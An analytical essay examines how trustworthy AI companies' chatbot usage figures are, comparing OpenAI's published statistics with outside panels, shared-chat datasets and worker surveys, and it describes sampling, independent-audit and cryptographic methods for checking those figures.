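*How People Use ChatGPT* lists an OpenAI affiliation for six of its seven authors. Three of the six also had university posts: Aaron Chatterji at Duke, and Zoe Hitzig and Christopher Ong at Harvard. David Deming of Harvard had no listed OpenAI affiliation. An outside co-author can refuse to put their name on a paper, but can't make the company publish a result it wants to keep private.

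At least one author disclosed other potentially relevant relationships, which are detailed on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issued the paper. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, but such boards protect the people whose data researchers use and don't check whether a classifier is accurate or whether the authors left out a finding. The authors offer their code on request, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on the private messages.

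In the acknowledgements, the economists thank Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, among others, for help and comments, so they were not working separately from the people who set the company's strategy. Managers often comment on company research, and the thanks don't show that Kwon changed anything.

### The complaint about OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, the study's second author, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the study came out. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this from unnamed sources, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarised the story in December.

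WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had left. Some believed that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

When Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up his team, which included a group of economic researchers.

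In an internal message responding to Cunningham's departure, which WIRED also saw, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it also builds the technology. He could have meant that OpenAI should publish bad news together with a plan for dealing with it, or that it should hold the news back until it has a plan. OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits.

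Cunningham's account carries more weight than a general suspicion about company motives because it comes from someone who did the research. But the public has only short quotations from it, reported by journalists. The quotations concern economic research as a whole and don't identify a usage figure that OpenAI changed or withheld.

Cunningham now works at METR, which evaluates AI models, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. OpenAI's suggested citation for the October 2026 data, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), still lists Cunningham and Hitzig among the nine authors. That may only be credit for their earlier work, so Cunningham may not have checked or approved the new figures.

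Some results are missing, and outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld them because they were weak or because they were unwelcome. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI told researchers at Stanford University that users can rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, but that it doesn't publish a summary of the ratings. Signals also has no equivalent of the 2025 study's interaction quality ratings, on which human labellers barely agreed.

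### How OpenAI describes its results

The clearest examples of favourable treatment are in OpenAI's descriptions of its research, because anyone can compare them with the research itself. The abstract of the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues reports that a growing share of messages is unrelated to work. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gave only the split, roughly 30% work and 70% non-work, and added that both kinds of use were still growing. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the announcement wouldn't learn that work was becoming a smaller part of ChatGPT use. At an OpenAI event the next day, the host introduced the study with "Speaking of boosting productivity".

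OpenAI also described Asking as a "highly rated category" and concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. The ratings appear to be the study's unreliable interaction quality labels, not users' opinions of the answers.

The announcement repeatedly refers to the economic value that ChatGPT creates. A classifier can count requests for help with a budget, but it can't measure whether the help saved anyone time or money. The claim isn't limited to marketing, since Deming and his coauthors also conclude in the paper's abstract that ChatGPT provides economic value by helping people make decisions.

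In the August 2026 schoolwork report, OpenAI says the usage patterns show how students "move toward mastery". The data don't fully support this claim, since OpenAI can't yet distinguish practice from quick answers.

The same report has a chapter on how teachers save time. Its main figure is 1.9 million messages about four kinds of task, such as lesson planning, between January 1 and July 16, or about 68,000 a week. Americans sent more than 180 million messages a week about coursework even in summer, over 2,600 times as many. Teachers probably use ChatGPT for many other tasks, but the chapter makes a very small use look prominent.

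### Some figures come with much more detail than others

In the report that launched Signals, OpenAI set out four aims: to make AI adoption more transparent, to support decisions about jobs and economic policy, to give researchers and journalists credible data, and to build trust by protecting privacy. It also said the data could support independent analysis and scrutiny.

Signals goes some way towards this. OpenAI publishes the classifier instructions, the sampling method and the privacy calculations, and its licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the tables if they credit the company. OpenAI provides much less with some of its other figures:

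| Figures | What OpenAI published | What readers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Instructions, methods and downloadable tables | Error rates on private messages and total message counts |
| Schoolwork, August 2026 | Counts, percentages and charts | Classifier instructions and a precise definition of self-testing |
| Law enforcement referrals, October 2026 | "Over 200" in three months | Earlier totals, the number of users checked, and outcomes |

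Signals also has gaps. In version 1.0, OpenAI ranked countries by messages per person but didn't publish the figures, so readers couldn't tell whether two countries next to each other in the ranking were almost equal or far apart. It published nine breakdowns for India as charts, without downloadable data.

OpenAI's figure on referrals to law enforcement is the hardest to interpret. The company said on October 30 that it had made more than 200 from July to September 2026, and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests or charges. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the figure whether referrals are increasing or how many were mistaken.

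As evidence of the benefit, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Two cases can't show what more than 200 referrals achieved. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country.

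OpenAI already publishes other sensitive counts regularly. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In an earlier edition of its child safety figures, OpenAI explained that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content. It could publish a similar series for referrals, with similar counting rules.

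### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores usage data

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Five of the indicators concern usage data and cover the channels from which a company collects it, the amount of use, the categories of use, the rules for keeping and deleting data, and use by country.

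The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and usage data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies. But they also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to publish.

OpenAI scored zero on the amount of use, the categories of use and use by country, and received a point for its data retention policy. The researchers made this assessment before Signals existed, so it is out of date. Their example of what would earn the point for categories is a quarterly dataset that sorts queries into 20 groups, which is close to what Signals provides. Its country rankings might earn another point. OpenAI would probably still score zero on the amount of use, because Signals gives shares, not totals.

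The index measures whether a company publishes something, not whether it is accurate, so a company could earn the point for categories with a badly mislabelled dataset. Wan and colleagues also had a possible conflict of interest, because Kevin Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies they scored. They say they completed the scores before he started, and that another author independently reviewed his work.

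### What companies might want the figures to show

A company's usage statistics have several audiences, which may want different things. The table shows how each interest would probably influence the statistics. These are inferences, and no public evidence connects any of them to a change in a particular figure.

| Audience | Figures likely to help the company |
|---|---|
| Investors | Fast growth and valuable uses at work |
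| Advertisers | Much personal use, especially shopping, by people who see ads |
| Regulators | Wide benefits, few job losses and little harm |
| Courts hearing claims of harm | Few users in danger, or signs that safeguards work |

OpenAI published the report that launched Signals under the label "Global affairs". In its global affairs newsletter, which includes *Pacing our model development*, the company called for changes to SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI. It therefore has reasons to want lawmakers to see its products as useful.

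If a company faces legal claims, a low count of users in crisis could help its defence, but any count could also show that it knew about the problem, so measuring nothing might be safest. OpenAI nevertheless published its estimates of mental health emergencies. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, the company also explained how it handles threats of violence while the media were covering incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to criticism, but people were also asking about its safeguards then.

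These interests could favor either a high or a low work share. A high share might persuade investors that ChatGPT is worth paying for, while a low one suggests more personal use to sell to advertisers. A critic could therefore attribute either a rise or a fall in the 32.2% to self-interest, but because that explanation fits both results, it is not evidence that OpenAI distorted either of them.

Critics have treated Anthropic's warnings in the same way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that AI could automate much white-collar work. eWeek reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. If OpenAI benefits from optimistic findings about jobs and Anthropic from pessimistic ones, readers can't judge either company's data by asking who benefits.

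### The companies' case

OpenAI has published some unfavorable findings. Two don't suit its image as a maker of tools for work: the work share of consumer messages has fallen, and programming was only a small part of use in the 2025 study. Deming told the Harvard Gazette in *The fear* (2025) that use was "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected, and that this would probably disappoint anyone who thinks AI is taking over the world. OpenAI's schoolwork report cites a trial with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey in which unrestricted AI use lowered later test results by 17%. The fall in the work share is less embarrassing, though, for a company that sells ads to people using ChatGPT for personal reasons.

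The published instructions are a stronger argument because they let outsiders find problems. Critics can see that OpenAI never defines unpaid work or job applications, and they can run the same instructions on other conversations. This would have been much harder if OpenAI had published only the percentages.

Privacy is also a real reason to withhold information. If a small country had only one law enforcement referral, publishing that number could help people identify the user. But privacy doesn't explain every omission. OpenAI could publish the worldwide number of referrals in earlier quarters, or the instructions for its schoolwork classifier, without revealing anything about a particular person.

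Showing that a company biased a statistic requires evidence of more than a motive. The evidence might be an internal result that the company withheld because it was unwelcome, a definition that staff changed after seeing the figures, or classifier errors that staff left uncorrected because the errors helped the company. No such case is public for a chatbot usage statistic, but this is only mildly reassuring because most of the evidence would be in company records that outsiders can't inspect without an audit or a legal right of access.

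## What data collected outside the companies shows

AI companies hold the most complete records of chatbot use, but outside researchers also study it by recruiting people who agree to share their conversations, collecting chats that users have made public, or asking workers which tasks they use AI for. Each method misses different people, so comparing the results helps to show which company figures are reliable.

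### Panels and donated histories

The Rutgers University panel consists of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults.

The researchers have more information about these people than OpenAI's files contain. For example, they found that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers, whereas OpenAI's files have no breakdown for parents. They can also study how users respond to an answer. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to what ChatGPT had said about politics, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%, or fewer than 600 conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one political conversation in 500 could produce nearly all of those.

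The panel misses ChatGPT users who don't want researchers to see their conversations. They may have more health information they want to keep private, or work for an employer who forbids sharing. The project's home page doesn't explain how participants were recruited or whether the results are weighted to match the population. The project would need to do both the recruiting and the weighting well for its figures to represent American users.

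Commercial panels can be even harder to assess. *Straight to the Product* (2026), a study of how chatbots recommend shops, uses a panel that records people's web browsing and their conversations with five chatbots, so researchers can see whether someone visited a shop after a chatbot suggested it. A chatbot company's logs normally can't show this. But the study withholds the size of the panel and the number of users behind each result as commercially sensitive.

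*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes how researchers collected the donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited people through Clickworker, a website that offers small online jobs. Participants exported their conversations from ChatGPT, uploaded the file and gave their age, gender and country. Software then removed names, locations and other identifying details.

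The histories run from each person's first conversation to February 2026. Because each history comes in one file, donors are less likely to share only their most interesting chats, although they could delete some before exporting.

The donors were not typical of their countries. Two-thirds were men, 77% were under 35 and only one was 65 or older. The researchers also dropped people with ten or fewer messages, which removed many casual users. The remaining 1,057 donors had a median of 427 messages but a mean of about 1,030, so the heaviest users strongly affect any percentage calculated across all messages.

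### Conversations that users made public

A recent version of WildChat contains 3.2 million conversations from people who let its creators publish them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. These users knew that others might read what they typed, and people who already had a good chatbot had little reason to take part.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the first problem. ChatGPT and its competitors let users create a public link to a conversation. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for such links. They found 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. The conversations averaged 4.6 exchanges between user and chatbot, compared with 1.6 in WildChat.

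Most people whose conversations are in ShareChat probably weren't thinking about researchers when they typed. But the dataset includes only conversations that users later chose to share and whose links the Internet Archive found, so a surprising answer posted on Reddit is much more likely to be included than a routine email to a landlord.

This selection probably affects the topics. Yan and colleagues used 24 detailed categories and seven broad groups that closely resemble OpenAI's. In the ChatGPT conversations, 34.2% of messages were requests for information and roughly 10 to 11% involved writing. In OpenAI's 2025 study, each had a 24% share by mid-2025.

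The most likely main cause of the gap is that people choose which conversations to share, and they have more reason to share an interesting fact than an edited paragraph. Classifier errors could explain some of it, because the small language model that assigned the topics matched the human labels on only 82 of 100 test messages. The older conversations in ShareChat don't explain it, because OpenAI's earlier data had more writing and less information seeking, so including older chats should have had the opposite effect.

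ShareChat's headline figure of 39.6% for information seeking appears to be a simple average of the five chatbots' shares, so Claude's 946 conversations count as much as ChatGPT's 102,740. The search service Perplexity, where the share was 63.3%, raises the average considerably. If every message counted equally, the figure would be about 36%.

The Washington Post used the same kind of links for an analysis published in November 2025. It downloaded 93,268 ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive and kept about 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. Reporters classified a random sample of 500 by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. They also used OpenAI's models and published methods to classify 2,000 conversations, including those 500.

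That margin doesn't account for the difference between shared conversations and all the others, which could be much larger. The same problem affects the Post's finding that ChatGPT began its answers with words such as "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". Counting words produces few classification errors, but users may prefer to share answers that agree with them.

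Some users may not have expected strangers to find their links. The Post found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in the conversations. Shared chats can therefore include private matters, but nobody knows how many similar conversations people did not share.

### The Rutgers panel and OpenAI's figures

The Rutgers panel is the best available comparison for ChatGPT use in the United States, but its categories rarely match OpenAI's. The table's OpenAI figures for work and images are worldwide shares for September 2026, as reported by Rijo, and the health figure comes from a separate OpenAI report. OpenAI's files break topics down by country and month, so researchers could make a closer comparison for US users.

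| Use | Rutgers, share of conversations | OpenAI, share of messages | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Below 10.2% | 32.2% | Mostly definition |
| Making images | Below 10.2% | 8.8%, including other media | No clear difference |
| Health | 10.2% | More than 5% | Definition, unit and possibly sample |
| Politics, government and law | 7.8% | No matching category | Not comparable |

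Rutgers found that health was the largest subject, at 10.2%, so work and making images must each be below that. If the share of work-related conversations in the panel matched OpenAI's figure, at least two-thirds of them must have been listed under a different main subject. That is plausible, because each conversation gets only one main subject, so a designer's request for an image could count under images instead of work.

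The sample could also contribute to the gap. Panel members may avoid sharing conversations about their employer's business, and Americans may use ChatGPT for work more or less often than people elsewhere. Researchers can't separate these effects from differences in definition using the published totals alone. They could apply OpenAI's instruction for classifying work use to the panel's conversations, and any remaining gap would come from the sample, the unit of counting or the model used.

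The health gap is harder to explain. It could arise because health conversations are shorter, or because the panel includes more people who are ill or caring for someone. Neither source publishes the average length of health conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the panel's makeup.

Use of ChatGPT for schoolwork drops in summer in both the Rutgers panel and the US message counts from OpenAI's August 2026 report. This pattern is more reliable than either source's estimate of how common schoolwork is, because classifier errors that stay the same all year wouldn't create a summer drop.

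### What workers report in a survey

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US workers, including those who don't use AI, about their jobs and their use of AI. David Deming, a coauthor, also worked on OpenAI's 2025 study.

They added questions to a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which has about 5,000 respondents each time. Across four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, the sample included 13,920 employed people. Each worker went through three steps:

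1. They typed in their job title and chose the matching occupation.
2. They saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for that occupation and selected those they did in their job.
3. If they used generative AI at work, they selected the activities it regularly helped them with.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues describe its use as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no activity had a rate above 70%. Adoption was 81% among computer programmers and 8% among receptionists and information clerks.

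Bick and colleagues then grouped the detailed activities into the same 332 categories that OpenAI uses and compared the survey with data from three chatbots. Correlation measures how closely two sets of shares move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.

| Source | Largest activity's share of AI use | Ten largest activities together | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
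| Survey | 4.1% | 22.2% | |
| OpenAI | 15.1% | 53.0% | 0.11 |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 46.0% | 0.34 |
| Microsoft | 23.2% | 60.8% | 0.10 |

The chatbot data is much more concentrated. The top activity is editing written materials in OpenAI's data, designing computer systems in Anthropic's, and gathering information in Microsoft's. The correlations between the companies' figures are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

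### Why chat logs favour generic activities

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the way O*NET describes work. Its activities often combine what someone does with why they do it. For example, lawyers edit text, but O*NET includes this in drafting legal documents. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a separate activity.

A classifier usually sees the text but not the user's occupation. If a lawyer pastes in a clause and asks for clearer wording, "Edit written materials or documents" looks like the best match. If an economist asks for help analysing data for a research project, the classifier may choose data analysis, which belongs to other occupations, even though O*NET lists research as an activity for economics professors.

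In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 10 editors, 30 lawyers, 30 researchers and 30 managers each ask a chatbot to edit one document. A classifier that followed O*NET and was given their occupations would put the 10 editors' requests under editing and the rest under legal drafting, research and management. A classifier given only the text might put all 100 under editing.

The differences between the survey and OpenAI's data support this explanation. Bick and colleagues squared the difference in share for each activity, and a single activity accounted for half of the total. Among activities that were more common in OpenAI's data than in the survey, the ten largest differences accounted for 97% of that group's squared total. Among those that were less common, the ten largest accounted for only 67%. We would expect this pattern if conversations that belonged under many specific labels had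 been given a few generic ones instead.

The survey's largest activity, "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", made up 4.1% of AI use in the survey but almost none in the chatbot data. A manager is more likely to ask a chatbot for a schedule, a memo or a summary than to ask it to direct an organisation's operations, and each of those requests has a more obvious label.

The label "editing" can be accurate, since the lawyer did want the text edited, and earlier rounds of the survey found that writing was the most common basic activity people used AI for. But the label is misleading when economists use it to work out which occupations use AI, because some of the lawyers' use is then attributed to editors. The unrepresentative mix of users on each platform is a separate source of error. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying conversations by basic activity instead, and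 they note that OpenAI researchers have begun to label widely shared tasks as generic.

### What the survey could get wrong

Some of the contrast comes from the survey's design. Workers could select only activities listed for their own occupation, so a lawyer couldn't report editing as a separate activity. The survey's figure of 0.1% for editing therefore doesn't mean people rarely edit text with AI. The list was also limited to ten activities, so it left out less important parts of a job, which may be the parts people hand to a chatbot.

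The survey also ignores how often people use AI for each activity. Bick and colleagues express an activity's share of chats as:

share of chats = (activity's share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use) / total chats

The survey measures only the first two terms in the brackets. Suppose equal numbers of workers use AI for editing and for planning, but editing takes nine messages and planning takes one. The survey would show an even split, but editing would make up 90% of the messages. The chatbot data could therefore be more concentrated than the survey data even if every label were correct.

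Message counts can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Microsoft count conversations instead, and their data is also highly concentrated. But people may start more conversations for some activities than for others, and the survey doesn't measure that either.

Respondents may also forget uses or fail to notice AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as lower bounds. On the other hand, the respondents belong to a commercial online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than other workers. The survey's weights correct for differences in age, education and occupation, but not for comfort with technology. Still, its estimate of ChatGPT adoption matches one from a survey that recruited people from randomly selected addresses, which makes a large error in overall adoption less likely.

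Bick and colleagues combined the 332 activities into 37 groups to test whether the disagreement came from confusion between similar activities. The correlation with OpenAI's data rose from 0.11 to 0.54, but with Microsoft's only from 0.10 to 0.21. Confusion between similar activities therefore explains part of the disagreement. The rest could come from differences in users, in the number of chats per use or in dates. The Anthropic data came out in March 2025, five months before the first of these surveys.

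### An index built from public chats

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tried to reproduce the companies' results with data that anyone can download. Their method has four steps:

1. They took 1,674,316 unique English conversations from WildChat.
2. gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, judged whether each request was related to work, professional tasks or career activities. It kept 789,768, or 47.2%.
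3. The same model summarised each remaining request, and a second model found the three O*NET tasks with the closest meaning.
4. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, removed tasks that didn't fit. This left 668,380 conversations with at least one task.

The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis or change a step. The analysis isn't fully open, though, because it uses GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through OpenAI. The project received government funding and a gift from OpenAI.

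Somerstep and colleagues describe the 47.2% share they found for "career activities" in WildChat as remarkably similar to the 47% work share that OpenAI's study found for June 2024. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because WildChat covers several years rather than one month, its users are different, and "career activities" is broader than OpenAI's wording. Somerstep and colleagues also write that OpenAI's study found a higher rate in 2025, but the work share in that study fell to 27%.

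The other results match the companies' only in part:

- Computing, business, finance and the arts were all more common in the index than in the US workforce. This resembles Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic's largest group was computing and theirs was the arts.
- Legal work had the lowest use among white-collar fields in both.
- Somerstep and colleagues name four of the top activities in OpenAI's study, and three of them are in their own top ten. Choosing ten of O*NET's 41 broad activities at random would include about one of the four.
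- They found AI use in at least 75% of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's study. Their dataset is smaller, so it contains fewer examples of rare tasks, although they adjusted the threshold to allow for this.

The open index attributed more use to protective services, a group that includes police officers and security guards, than Anthropic's index did. Somerstep and colleagues trace this to translation requests, which their system matched to a task in that group. Most people who ask a chatbot for a translation probably don't work in protective services, so this looks like the problem that Bick and colleagues describe.

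The matching step is also weak. The researchers compared how close tasks are in O*NET with the similarity scores from the model that compares meanings, and the correlation was only 0.25. For the model that Anthropic had used, it was 0.20. The final filter can remove a bad match, but it can't restore the right task if that task wasn't among the first three.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when their errors are likely to differ. The Washington Post and ShareChat both found their conversations through links in the Internet Archive, and probably have many in common. If they reported the same percentage for a topic, that would be little evidence about the conversations people never share.

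Figures can also match by coincidence. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.3% of the donated conversations, and 22% of the Rutgers conversations concerned health, but these figures measure different things. A question about how vaccines work is about health but reveals nothing personal, while someone planning a hiking trip may mention a bad knee in a conversation that isn't about health.

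The evidence is better for the claim that most consumer use is not for work. Work made up 32.2% of messages in Signals, 20.8% of conversations in the donated histories and 47.2% in the open index. The donors were people who did paid jobs online, so they may use ChatGPT for work more than others do. The classifier's errors in that study also tended to inflate the work share. Both biases would raise the donors' figure, but it is still the lowest of the three.

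That agreement supports "less than half" but not a more precise number, and it doesn't extend to workplace accounts, which are largely or entirely missing from all three sources.

The chatbot data in the study by Bick and colleagues shows how datasets can agree because they share the same errors, and how that agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. When the 332 activities were ranked from most to least common, the three companies' rankings had correlations of 0.62 to 0.69 with each other, but 0.35 to 0.57 with the survey's ranking. The companies have different users and products, but their classifiers all lack reliable information about the user's job. Data from a fourth chatbot, classified in the same way, might well match the other three and still attribute the lawyers' editing to editors.

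## How outsiders could check the companies' figures

OpenAI's 32.2% work share is right only if four claims are true:

1. The log contains all the messages that the figure should cover.
2. OpenAI drew the sample from that log in the way it describes.
3. The labels on the sampled messages are accurate.
4. The published percentage follows from those labels.

Outsiders can partly test the last two claims today. For the first two, they need OpenAI's cooperation or a legal right of access. The table shows what each method could test:

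| Method | Complete log | Sample as stated | Accurate labels | Total follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the instructions on public chats | No | No | Only for those chats | No |
| Repeating the count with another company's model | No | No | Partly | No |
| Comparing the published tables | No | No | No | Partly |
| Approved annotators labelling private messages | No | Only if they draw the sample | Yes | Roughly |
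| Analysis in a secure environment | No | If it holds the full log | If researchers can read messages | Yes |
| Audit by an independent body | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed commitments and proofs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Checks that need little or no private data

Anyone can run OpenAI's published instructions on public chats, as several researchers in earlier sections did. This shows how a model applies the instructions, for example whether it labels job applications as work. It can't show how accurate the labels are on private messages, or that OpenAI used the same model.

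A second company's model can point to likely mistakes. If two models label the same 2,000 messages and disagree on 200, people can read just those 200 to see which model was right. They would miss any messages that both models mislabeled in the same way. OpenAI could run another company's downloadable model on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send its users' private messages to a competitor.

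Readers can also check whether the tables fit together. In the first Signals release, OpenAI published each topic's share of messages, the work share within each topic, and the overall work share. These should satisfy:

overall work share = sum over all topics of (topic's share × work share within the topic)

Suppose Writing makes up 20% of messages and half of those are for work. Work-related writing is then 10% of all messages, so if 32% of all messages are for work, Writing should make up about 31% of work messages. OpenAI also publishes Writing's share of work messages, so outsiders can compare the two figures. Rounding and the added noise cause small differences, but a gap of several points would suggest a mistake in the calculation. This check can't detect labelling errors, because the figures can agree even when messages are labelled badly.

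### How many messages people would have to label

The most direct test of the labels is to let approved annotators read a random sample of private messages under confidentiality rules. To estimate a share of about 30% within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need:

1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.02² ≈ 2,017 messages

The check needs about 2,000 hand-labeled messages, whether the log holds a hundred million messages or a hundred billion. At 30 seconds a message, one person could label them in about 17 hours. Two people labeling every message would take about 34 hours of work, plus the time to settle disagreements. A company that can classify a million messages a month could easily do this.

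Prediction-powered inference, which combines human labels with the classifier's, would need only about 600 human labels if the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. But the estimate relies on the company's own machine-labelled total and would be wrong if the company misreported it, so an auditor who doubts the company should use a larger human-labelled sample instead.

By auditing two months, outsiders could measure the change between them to within about 3 points, easily enough to confirm a fall as large as the 19.4 points reported in Signals. July 2024 would be harder to audit than a recent month because some people have since deleted their conversations.

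The annotators would also need a more precise definition than OpenAI's, which leaves unclear whether unpaid work counts. They should choose the 2,017 messages themselves, because if OpenAI chose them, the audit would test the labels on those messages but not how OpenAI samples.

This design fails for a share of 0.15%. A sample of 2,017 would contain about three real cases, and there is a 5% chance that it would contain none. A margin of 2 points would also be useless for such a small share. To match the relative precision of the first audit, the margin would have to be 0.01 points:

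1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0001² ≈ 575,000 messages

One person would need about 600 eight-hour days to label them. Auditors would instead have to sample likely cases more often and weight the results, as Pinterest does. They would also need to read some messages that the company's system classified as safe.

### Secure environments and auditors

A company can also let researchers work with its logs in a secure environment, like the clean room OpenAI used for part of the 2025 study. If the environment holds the full logs, researchers can draw new samples, try other definitions and recalculate the totals. To judge whether the labels are right, they also need permission to read some messages.

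Outsiders can be granted access to a company's data and still find it slow to use. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, OpenAI offered to let the other side inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times, complain in a motion for sanctions that working there took dozens of emails and calls and numerous trips across the country.

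An independent auditor with broad powers could test more than researchers who see only the log. The auditor could compare the log with server or billing records that the research team doesn't control. If the servers had handled 75 billion messages in a month and the log held 60 billion, the company would have to explain the difference. The auditor could also ask staff whether the company had calculated any figures it decided not to publish.

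An auditor can't recover text that a company never stored. OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers from API customers with zero data retention, so an auditor might be able to count their requests but not classify them. Consumer logs have gaps too. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the copyright case *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, noted OpenAI's statement that it had not retained some Free, Plus and Pro conversations (Wang, 2025).

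### Signed commitments, trusted hardware and proofs

Cryptography could let a company prove some things about its figures without showing anyone the messages. It would begin by committing to a log:

1. A program combines each message with a secret random number and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the message changes. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short message such as "thanks" and checking the guess against its fingerprint.
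2. The program hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint is left. This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. The company signs and publishes the last fingerprint.

From then on, if the company adds, removes or edits a message, the log will no longer match the published fingerprint. The company can prove that a message was in the log by revealing the message, its random number and the other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. For a day with 2.5 billion messages, the proof needs only about 32 fingerprints.

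After the company publishes its commitment, a public random number, such as a lottery result, can determine which messages go into the sample, so that the company can't choose convenient ones.

Trusted hardware could show which classifier labelled the conversations. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't normally look into or change. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a built-in key. If the program is set up to add fingerprints of the model, the messages and the results to the signed record, outsiders can check that the stated classifier produced the total from the sample the company committed to. They still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken into such isolated areas.

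The company can compute a cryptographic proof that a model with a certain fingerprint gave certain labels to the committed messages. Others can verify the proof without seeing the model or the text, and without relying on a chip maker. But producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. At one minute per message (an illustrative figure), proofs for a million messages would take one machine almost two years.

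Spot checks would reduce the cost. The company could commit to all its labels and then prove 500 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the labels had not come from the stated model, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

At the same speed, this would take about eight hours. OpenAI could also use these methods to publish its classifier's fingerprint with each release of Signals. Readers would then know whether the model had changed, without OpenAI having to reveal it.

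None of this shows that the log is complete. A company that left out a million conversations before making its commitment could still produce valid proofs for everything else. Users could help by checking that their own messages are in the tree. If 0.1% of messages were missing at random and 10,000 users each checked one, at least one user would almost certainly find a message missing. But people who have deleted their accounts are unlikely to check, and nobody would notice fake messages that the company had added.

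A proof also can't show that a category makes sense. If the classifier's instructions were to count every recipe as work, the proof would confirm that the classifier had followed them.

### What access outsiders have today

AI companies have recently given outside assessors more access, but for other purposes. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

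According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations, transcripts from training and testing, and safety documents. The list doesn't include users' conversations or usage statistics. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control.

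Critics say the access is too narrow even for safety. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Researchers who want assessors to have more access also give priority to things other than usage data. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the companies, the agents' security controls, and model alignment.

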